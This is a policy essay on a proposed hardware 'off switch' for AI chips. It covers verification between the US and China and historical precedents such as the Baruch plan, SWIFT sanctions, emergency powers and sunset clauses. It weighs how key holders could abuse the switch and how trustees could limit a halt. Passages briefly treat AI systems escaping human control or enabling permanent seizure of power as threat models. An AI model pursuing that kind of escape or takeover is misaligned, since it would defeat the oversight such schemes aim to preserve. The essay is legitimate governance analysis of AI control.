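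A threat also works only if the other side believes that accepting the deal will end the pressure, and China could reasonably doubt that. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American chip controls as caught between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and predicts something in between. China has also shown with the H20 and H200 that access to American chips matters less to it than Washington assumed. A ban on chip-making tools would probably hurt China more, but it would also give China another reason to build its own tools, and the threat would have little force once it had them.

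Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a narrower agreement. The two governments would list early signs of danger in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or a sudden jump in a company's use of compute. If these signs outpaced safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice.

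A country does better by keeping the agreement when d × F is greater than (1 − d) × g, where d is the chance of catching a cheat, F is what the country loses if caught, and g is what it gains if nobody notices. If inspectors would catch 80% of violations, the loss has to be more than a quarter of the gain. A penalty that large is easy to arrange when the gain is a few months' lead in a commercial market. It may be impossible if a government believes that secretly building superintelligence would let it dominate the world. The agreement therefore depends on both governments believing that they couldn't control such a system.

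Wagman once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force. The task force's record on money laundering suggests that penalties are hardest to apply to large countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but two years later it still hadn't blacklisted Russia, despite repeated Ukrainian requests.

Inspectors have a better record with great powers. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk to check what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Advanced chip factories are also few, large and hard to hide. If 1% of the chips leaving a factory lacked a working lock, inspectors who took apart 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. They would have more trouble with an undeclared factory or an owner who disabled the lock after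 delivery.

Inspections also tend to stop when relations break down. Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear bases in August 2022, six months into its full-scale war in Ukraine. A switch would be partly protected against this, because locked chips would still need signatures after the inspectors left. But the country that expelled them could start removing the locks, and the other country would have to guess how much progress it had made.

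### Baruch's offer to Stalin

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority strong enough to bind a great power. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June. The authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. It would also license harmless uses and search for secret work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

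Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying the bombs before discussing controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto in the Security Council. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Even after those were gone, only the Americans and their wartime partners would have known how to make more. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations. The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

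China's position today resembles the Soviet one in some ways, since it is behind and a freeze would keep it there. A universal signature would remove the worst feature of Baruch's offer, because American and Chinese machines would stop at the same moment. Installing the locks would still take years, and either country could delay while the other installed its own. They could reduce this risk by working in stages, with each country fitting locks to, say, 10% of its machines and letting the other check them before starting the next 10%. There is also more to bargain over than in 1946, because both countries now have advanced AI and could lose control of it.

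### Treaties without the great powers

Governments have sometimes made treaties without the most powerful countries. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, although the United States, China and Russia stayed out. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost ended. The treaty also influenced the United States, which promised in 2014 to follow most of its rules outside the Korean peninsula. The United States dropped that policy in 2020, restored it in 2022 and sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 five members that border Russia announced they were leaving.

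The nuclear ban treaty, in force since January 2021, has had much less effect on the weapons themselves. It has more than 70 members, but none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined, and it hasn't led any of them to dismantle a warhead.

If the danger is an AI system that could spread or act worldwide, a halt in 190 countries gives little protection while the most advanced developers carry on in the United States and China. Without those two, the halt could cut compute by at most 9.5%, and the cut would fall on the countries least likely to have caused the danger. A landmine ban, by contrast, does some good for every country that joins, because each field without mines is safer whatever happens elsewhere.

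Smaller countries have a power over AI that they never had over nuclear weapons, because their companies supply much of the equipment. Suppose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan agreed to supply only locked chips, and to sell chipmaking tools only to factories that made locked chips. The buyers' governments wouldn't have to sign anything. If the world's stock of AI hardware doubled every year, the unlocked machines in use at the start would make up only about 6% of it after four years.

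Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington has legal power over their export. These countries could hardly impose a lock on American data centres against Washington's wishes. They would have a better chance with the chips China imports, if Washington agreed, but China has already shown that it would rather buy fewer foreign chips and make its own.

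## Could a switch held in reserve be used to control others?

Governments might accept a switch for emergencies, but it would be in place every day, and somebody could use it to control them in three ways. The first is a standby threat, which works without anyone carrying it out. A small country might vote with a key holder's sponsor because it knows what a halt would do to its hospitals and banks. Nobody has to mention the switch, so outsiders would find this harder to spot than a holder bargaining over one week's signature. The second is selective authorisation, in which permission for favoured machines replaces the signature that works for every machine. The third is mandate expansion, in which a mechanism meant for catastrophes is also used to enforce copyright, sanctions or rules about political content.

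If the switch's holder could authorise compute for some companies and not others, the switch's mandate would be much easier to expand. Nobody would stop most of the world's AI because one company had trained a model on pirated films, but a government that could switch off that company alone might well do it.

### How a shared network becomes leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states use shared networks against their opponents. Networks such as banking and the internet tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic passing through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the government also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the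 hub orders.

The off switch's hubs would be the key holders and the handful of companies, most of them American, that design the chips and therefore the lock. A universal signature would be of little use for surveillance, since a machine could receive it from a public broadcast without revealing its location. The licences in Petrie's design would reveal more, because each chip has to request its own.

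### SWIFT, Iran and Russia

SWIFT is a cooperative that banks founded in Belgium in 1973. It carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions, but holds no money itself. It has long described itself as neutral. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly subpoenaed records from SWIFT's American data centre for terrorism investigations, and SWIFT complied. Newspapers revealed this in 2006.

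Pressure to cut off Iran also came from the United States. In February 2012 the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill that threatened SWIFT and its directors with sanctions if it kept serving blacklisted Iranian banks. SWIFT said it would act once European law required it to. The EU's member states adopted a ban on 15 March. Two days later, before Congress had passed the bill, SWIFT disconnected up to 30 Iranian banks, which its chief executive called an "extraordinary and unprecedented step".

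SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions that November. Its Treasury secretary warned that SWIFT could face penalties. This time the EU opposed the sanctions and had forbidden European companies to comply with them. SWIFT still suspended some Iranian banks, as the United States had demanded, though it said it was acting for the stability of the financial system.

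Russia had more warning. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, Britain suggested cutting off Russian banks too. SWIFT said it wouldn't disconnect anyone merely because of political pressure, and the EU didn't order it to. Russia's central bank nevertheless began building its own messaging system, SPFS, that year. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and several allies announced two days later that they would remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. The EU's member states again made the legal decision, which had to be unanimous, and SWIFT disconnected seven banks on 12 March. The list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, because European buyers paid for Russian energy through them. The EU added Sberbank in June.

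The substitutes for SWIFT are modest. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 so that European firms could trade with Iran without sending money across the border. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Russia's messaging system, SPFS, carried only about a fifth of the financial messages inside Russia before the invasion of Ukraine. By early 2024 it had around 160 foreign participants in 20 countries, and Iran had agreed to link its own messaging system to SPFS.

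Over two decades, governments used SWIFT against terrorism, then a nuclear programme, then an invasion. Many people thought each use was justified, which is partly why it is hard to stop a mandate from expanding. The effect of the 2014 threat to cut Russia off is more worrying for the off switch. Russia stayed in Crimea, and the threat prompted it to start working on a way around the network. If governments used the AI switch to apply pressure, countries able to make their own chips would make them without locks, and a halt in a real emergency would stop less of the world's hardware.

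### Old powers, new purposes

An American company, Verisign, runs the shared directory of .com web addresses. The directory was not built to enforce copyright, but American officials have used it for that purpose. In 2011 they took over the .com address of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site that linked to sports broadcasts, for alleged copyright infringement, although Spanish courts had found the site lawful. They returned the address about nineteen months later.

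A government can also use an existing law against a new target. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes how the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude models for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon relied on a procurement statute previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. A federal judge found that the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. If a government instead retaliated by withdrawing a company's authorisation to run chips, the company could be out of business before a court ruled.

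### Testing Buterin's two safeguards

Buterin's all-or-nothing signature should make this kind of abuse harder, and the nuisance of weekly signing should keep the scheme out of consumer devices. The table lists changes that would undo these two safeguards.

| Change | Who could make it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips also check a list of blocked serial numbers | Chip designers, perhaps under government orders | Probably not, if an encrypted update could do it |
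| Chips need individual licences | Chip designers and key holders together | Yes, because owners would have to request them |
| Owners need a local permit to load the signature | Any government, for machines on its territory | Yes, unless the rule was secret |
| Holders secretly give one army signatures for future weeks | All three holders, if chips don't check for publication | Only if the army's machines visibly kept running in a halt |
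| Phones and laptops collect signatures automatically | Device makers or legislators | Engineers would, but most users wouldn't |

The blocked list is the most dangerous of these, because it could stop chosen machines without any key holder's agreement, while the holders went on signing for everybody. Nvidia's chips already run built-in software that only Nvidia can replace. If the lock depended on such software, Nvidia could add such a list, and the American government might try to order it to. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple refused publicly, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. If a company obeyed a secret order instead, outsiders might see only an encrypted update.

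Engineers could prevent this by putting the whole rule into permanent circuits and publishing the design. Anyone who wanted to change the rule would then need new chips, which foreign engineers could inspect. But nobody could repair a flaw in the lock. Permanent circuits also wouldn't stop a government from discriminating by law. Registering hardware and verifying its location, which *d/acc* mentions among other ways to implement a pause, would give such a government a ready-made list of machines.

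The nuisance of weekly signing is a much weaker protection, although people do sometimes rebel against such requirements. In June 2013 Microsoft said its new Xbox One games console would have to go online every 24 hours, and it dropped the requirement within two weeks because customers were so angry. But Microsoft's usual system for activating Windows in large organisations makes each computer try to renew its activation every seven days, and hardly any office workers know about it. The renewal happens in the background, and a computer that can't connect has 180 days before its activation runs out. A phone could collect a weekly signature just as quietly. This would most inconvenience people with poor connections, who have the least influence over device makers.

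Key holders would also have an honest reason to extend the scheme. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of operations needed to train AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, and a training run that takes sixteen H100 chips two years today would take a single chip about seven weeks. Scher and colleagues consider it morally undesirable to monitor consumer computers and doubt that it's possible, which is one reason their treaty restricts AI research as well as hardware. Buterin's plan doesn't restrict research, so future key holders might want to extend the switch to smaller and smaller machines.

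### Would the holder's own losses restrain it?

A holder whose own data centres would also stop has a reason not to threaten a halt. The sanctions on Russia are some evidence that such losses matter, since European governments made an exception for Gazprombank, the bank through which they paid for gas. A universal signature would have forced them to cut off everyone or no one. This is a good argument for Buterin's design, but it also suggests that governments would soon ask for a version that allowed exceptions.

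Some holders would lose little even under an all-or-nothing rule. The Red Cross and the UN agencies own hardly any AI hardware, although their funders may own a great deal. A country that was losing the AI race might welcome a halt, and so might one that had kept a large stock of chips without the lock. If two countries started out equal and a halt left one with five units of working compute and the other with half a unit, the first would have ten times as much until the halt ended.

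A developer that had just finished training a much stronger model could also gain from a halt. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so the developer might use its model on unlocked machines while its rivals couldn't train theirs. An official who knew about a halt in advance could bet against the shares of chip companies.

The restraint is strongest for a country that is ahead and has locks on nearly all of its hardware.

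### The case against any such power

Some people think nobody should have this power. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a physicist who runs the computing company Extropic. He is a leading voice of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. His debate with Buterin first aired on 25 March as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) and again on 9 April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

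According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. He also argued that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous developers pull ahead. On this view, a switch would give ambitious governments one more thing to seize, and each shutdown would help whoever had refused to install it.

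People who worry more about AI than Verdon does also distrust concentrated shutdown powers. Ryoji Morii, founder of the company Insynergy, told TechRound that officials could abuse such a power for political or commercial ends if too few people held it, but that it would be useless in a crisis if too many did.

Buterin shares much of this fear. Coinlive reported that he said in the debate that the prospect of AI giving a regime permanent, inescapable control kept him awake at night. It also reported that he thought it worth delaying human-level AI by four years to reduce the risks, but not by four hundred.

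An argument Buterin made later can be used against his own switch. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticises a plan supported by the blogger Scott Alexander. Under the plan, the AI companies most concerned about safety would build up a lead, pause together at the critical point, and release a safe superintelligence just before their rivals caught up. Buterin's objection draws on Alexander's own distinction between asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. The off switch is a symmetric weapon, because the chips stop whether a holder withholds its signature out of caution or spite. Treating all devices equally discourages abuse, but it doesn't give honest holders any advantage over dishonest ones.

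Buterin now recommends publicly available models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders as safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. The switch could be part of that oversight, though halting AI compute would weaken the defences.

Verdon's argument depends on how AI improves. Buterin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that exponential growth preserves the ratio between a leader and its rivals, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose that each developer's percentage growth rate is proportional to its present ability, as might happen if AI did most of the research, and that one developer starts with twice the ability of another. By the time the leader has improved tenfold, the other hasn't doubled, and a lead of 2 to 1 has become 11 to 1. Competition would then concentrate power unless rivals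 could copy the leader. So far they can, as Chinese developers have done with American models, which supports Verdon's argument.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty could aid authoritarianism, because a government could misuse the centralised data centres, monitored training runs and tracking of researchers that the treaty requires. But they think the present course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, little could stop the one to ten people in control of it from keeping power permanently. To limit abuse under the treaty, they suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

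They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. But the surveillance is a less reassuring precedent than they need. After 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism. In 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency was using this power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the bulk collection.

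The MIRI argument shows that power could become extremely concentrated without a switch, but it supports a standing ban better than a switch held in reserve. A ban that worked would keep anyone from building superintelligence. With a switch in reserve, the race would continue, so the world would have both powerful AI companies and powerful key holders, and they might cooperate.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the race ends with a few people in permanent control, and that the switch would prevent 30% of those cases. Leaving aside its other benefits, the switch would be worth having only if the chance that it would lead to equally lasting control were below 3%. A universal signature checked by permanent circuits might meet that standard, because its holders could only stop machines, and only until other hardware replaced the locked chips. Verdon's objection is much stronger against licences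 for individual machines, especially if one government issued them.

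## Can sunset clauses and narrow mandates limit the power?

Legislators who grant an emergency power usually try to keep it narrow and temporary. The treaty behind an off switch could borrow several of their methods. It could list the only purposes for which a holder may refuse to sign, set a maximum length for a halt, require a larger majority for each extension, and have a separate body review the halt. It could also contain a sunset clause, which would end the whole arrangement on a fixed date unless governments renewed it.

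A closed list of powers needs somebody to enforce it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, an American law of 1977, lists the economic measures a president may take against a foreign threat. Goitein (2025) notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that tariffs are not on the list, but Donald Trump used the law to impose them on nearly every country. The Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026, as Diamond (2026) describes in *One Emergency After Another*. The limit held in the end, but by then importers had been paying the tariffs for about a year.

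The list of permitted reasons for using an off switch could include the loss of control over an AI system and exclude trade disputes, sanctions and copyright. But a holder uses the switch by withholding its signature, so nobody could check its reason against the list unless it had to give one. The treaty could treat a missing signature as a fault if the holder published no reason within three days. The hardware should then restart, which requires a way to restart it without that holder.

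### Five powers with an expiry date

The table shows what happened to five emergency powers that would end unless somebody renewed them.

| Power | Who could renew it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | The president, every year | 52 in force in June 2025 |
| President's control of Washington's police, 2025 | Congress, after 30 days | Lapsed |
| 16 sections of the US Patriot Act | Congress, after four years | 14 made permanent |
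| French state of emergency, 2015–17 | Parliament, every two to seven months | Six renewals, then a permanent law |
| UK Coronavirus Act | House of Commons, every six months for two years | Survived every vote; most powers ended on time |

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop American emergencies from lasting indefinitely. A Senate committee had set out to study one declared in 1950 and found that four were still in force. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it in the 90 days before its anniversary. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) reproduces a message in which the president cites this rule while extending a 2015 emergency over cyberattacks.

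Renewal soon became routine. The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* counts 52 emergencies, up from 34 in October 2019 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). Those that use the 1977 economic powers have lasted nearly nine years on average. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979 and was renewed in November 2025 (Brennan Center, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, 2026). Another emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the president then continued it anyway. If a chip had enforced the deadline, the power would have expired automatically.

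Congress was meant to be a second check. The Act requires both houses to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency, but they have rarely done so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and only one became law. That resolution ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to end it himself. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, the president has been able to veto such resolutions, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. In 2025 the House avoided votes that its members could otherwise have forced. According to National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*, it declared that, for this purpose, each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day".

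The Washington police case ended differently because the president couldn't renew the power himself. Goitein reports that, as the 30-day limit approached, Trump threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control of the force, although no emergency law would have allowed it. Congress didn't extend the power, so it lapsed in September 2025, but the troops Trump had sent to the city stayed under other laws. The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would apply the same 30-day rule to every national emergency. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, a House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but it never reached a floor vote.

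The Patriot Act of 2001 widened the government's surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. Congress made 14 of its 16 expiring sections permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two. The government used one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After newspapers exposed this, Congress let the section lapse for a day in June 2015 and restored it only with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when politicians couldn't agree on new terms, and Congress did not revive it in the following years. The expiry date did little until the public learned how the government was using the power, but after that it gave critics leverage.

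France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. President Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that it would end later that month, but a truck attack in Nice that evening killed 86 people and parliament renewed the emergency again. Before it ended in November 2017, parliament wrote milder versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could now close places of worship and confine suspects to a particular town without a state of emergency. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament postponed the date and then made them permanent in July 2021.

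Britain's six-monthly votes on the Coronavirus Act were a weak check, because MPs could only keep or reject its temporary powers as a whole. MPs kept the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March, and in October 2021 nobody demanded a count. The Act's two-year limit was a stronger check, and most of the powers ended in March 2022, though by then vaccines had made the disease much less deadly. The lockdowns had rested mainly on a 1984 public health law, which these votes didn't cover.

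Sunset clauses worked best when the danger had visibly passed, or when the person using the power needed someone else's consent to keep it. During a halt to AI, people could rarely see whether the danger had passed, so the treaty would have to require that consent.

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, two economists who compare emergency provisions around the world, found them in about nine out of ten constitutions. They found that natural disasters of a given severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. The result is a correlation, and badly run countries might both write such constitutions and cope poorly with disasters. It also doesn't test expiry dates. But it is a reason to doubt that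 an emergency power works better with fewer limits.

### Making each renewal harder

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator". After a terrorist attack, the government could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature wasn't sitting. A simple majority of legislators could then approve an emergency for two or three months. Extending it would take 60% of the votes for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every two months from then on. Ackerman expects a government that will soon need its opponents' votes to use its powers more carefully. Opposition parties would also hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the government couldn't hide its mistakes from them.

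Israel's parliament can renew a state of emergency every year by simple majority, and the country has been under one since it was founded. The Roman Republic, by contrast, appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, each for at most six months with no renewal, and Ackerman reports that none overstayed.

The French votes suggest that the escalator would not have changed much. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, the one after the Nice attack by 489 to 26, and another in December 2016 by 288 to 32, all majorities of more than 80%. The May 2016 extension passed by only 46 to 20, just under the 70% that Ackerman would have required by then, but most deputies were absent, and more would surely have come if the result had been in doubt.

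*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule 2011) argues that Ackerman's plan is self-defeating. One reason to think so is that legislators frightened enough to need the escalator might vote to suspend it, much as the House suspended its calendar. This would be harder under a treaty, because many governments would have to agree to change the rule.

Ackerman's own reasoning raises a more serious problem for applying his escalator to an off switch. He designed it for terrorism because he thought a democracy would survive even a terrible attack, so the greater risk was that emergency powers would become permanent. He accepts that a threat to the state's existence calls for much more caution about limiting those powers, and the AI catastrophe Buterin fears is a threat of that kind.

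Frequent supermajority renewals would make a two-year halt much harder to sustain. Suppose the fifteen-seat council in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft had to renew the halt on Ackerman's timetable. From the seventh month, each renewal would need 12 votes, so any four states could end the halt. The council would hold nine such votes within the two years. If each had an independent 90% chance of passing, the halt would last the full two years only 39% of the time. If the steps lasted six months instead of two, the council would hold only one vote at the 80% threshold, in the eighteenth month. That timetable seems more suitable for a danger that researchers may need years to understand.

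### How the sanctions on Iran returned

The closest international precedent for the weekly signature is the "snapback" rule in Security Council resolution 2231. It restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany complained and the Council did not vote to continue sanctions relief. Any permanent member could have vetoed continuing the relief.

Nobody had to use a veto, because a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

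Sanctions relief for Iran and permission for chips to run have the same structure. Once the clock starts, each ends unless several parties act to continue it, and a single important party can block that. But Iran's clock started only when somebody complained, while Buterin's scheme starts a new one every week.

The snapback also had a sunset clause, under which the power to use it would have expired on 18 October 2025. The three European governments offered to postpone that date if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks, but Iran's response didn't satisfy them, and they let the sanctions return before the power expired. An expiry date on the off switch could create the same pressure to act before the deadline. In the last month of the scheme, a holder with doubtful evidence might order a halt because it would have no later chance.

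The restored sanctions have no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no time limit either, and the threat of an American or British veto helped keep most of them in place until 2003. The Council later began to set expiry dates, and an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea lapsed in May 2001, after the two countries had made peace. But an expiry date lets one permanent member end a measure by vetoing its renewal. Russia ended sanctions on Mali this way in August 2023, although 13 of the 15 members voted to renew them. No one should therefore have a veto over renewing a halt.

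### A halt without an end date

If hardware needs regular signatures to keep running, a shutdown has no expiry date and lasts until the signatures resume. Buterin wants a pause of one or two years, but under the unanimity rule one holder could make it permanent by never signing. By contrast, the emergency orders in MIRI's draft treaty lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

If chips restarted by themselves after, say, thirteen weeks unless they received an order to stay off, owners could shield their chips from that order. This is why Petrie doesn't rely on "off" signals. Before restarting, the chips have to wait for something that owners can neither block nor forge.

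The holders could instead prepare restart signatures when they set up the scheme and leave them with trustees. Suppose nine trustees in nine countries each keep a share, and any six can combine their shares to reconstruct the signatures. Thirteen weeks into a halt, the trustees would have to release the signatures unless a council had voted to renew the halt. A holder could no longer prolong the halt alone, and the hardware could restart even if a holder had lost its key.

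Silence would still keep the halt in place, but only if four trustees and the holder all stayed silent. If each body independently had a 20% chance of wanting to prolong an unjustified halt, the chance of getting stuck in one would fall from 49% under the unanimity rule to about 4%.

This remedy creates a new weakness, because signatures that can end a halt would exist before it began. Nobody knows in advance when a halt will start, so signatures with calendar dates would have to cover every week, and anyone who stole them could cancel a halt on its first day. ICANN shifted power to the keeper of its signatures in the same way when it stored them during the pandemic. If each trustee also had a 20% chance of being under the control of someone who wanted the machines to run, that person would control at least six of the nine about 0.3% of the time. This would raise the chance of a failed halt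 from 0.8% to about 1.1%, a reasonable increase in exchange for an end date if the trustees are independent.

Buterin's suggestion that chips check a public ledger could reduce the danger further. A chip could accept a restart signature only with proof that thirteen weeks had passed on the ledger without a recorded renewal. Stolen signatures would then not restart the chip early. An attacker could still end the halt at thirteen weeks by keeping the renewal off the ledger, so the council would need several ways to record it.

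### Waiting for the deadline

A fixed end date may make a halt easier to resist. A company that expects its machines back in thirteen weeks can keep its staff, plan its next model and refuse to negotiate. The danger may also outlast the deadline, because people can usually tell that a system is dangerous long before they know how to make it safe.

If companies waited out Buterin's pause, it would still give everyone else time to prepare, as intended. The companies also couldn't be sure that the halt would end on time if a council could renew it, and the French votes suggest that frightened politicians readily renew emergency measures. By the thirteenth week, inspectors might know which system had caused the alarm, so its government could keep that system off while everything else restarted. This wouldn't help if the government was protecting the system, or if every leading company already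 knew how to build another.

The escalator makes the second difficulty worse, because renewal gets harder even if the danger is growing. If new evidence let the council start again from a simple majority, the council could prolong a halt indefinitely by finding some every few months. Ackerman closes this loophole by requiring a new declaration of emergency to get the same share of votes as the one that has just lapsed. The requirement then falls by a step every two months. Under this rule, if a real danger appeared just after a long halt, a new halt would need 80% support. The treaty could make an exception by letting one holder stop the hardware for two weeks, but only on evidence that the council hadn't already considered.

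### Ending the whole arrangement

A sunset clause suits a scheme proposed as a stopgap, but governments could still choose to extend the scheme. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The opposite risk is that the scheme ends before governments agree on a replacement. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

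When the treaty ended, nobody would be left to sign for the chips and they would stop permanently, so the scheme would need a final signature that let every chip run indefinitely. If the holders waited until the last day to produce it, any one of them could refuse and stop every chip for good. If they produced it early, it would be very valuable to a thief, because it would unlock every chip. It would be safer to stop putting locks in new chips several years before the end date and keep signing for the old ones until their owners had replaced most of them.
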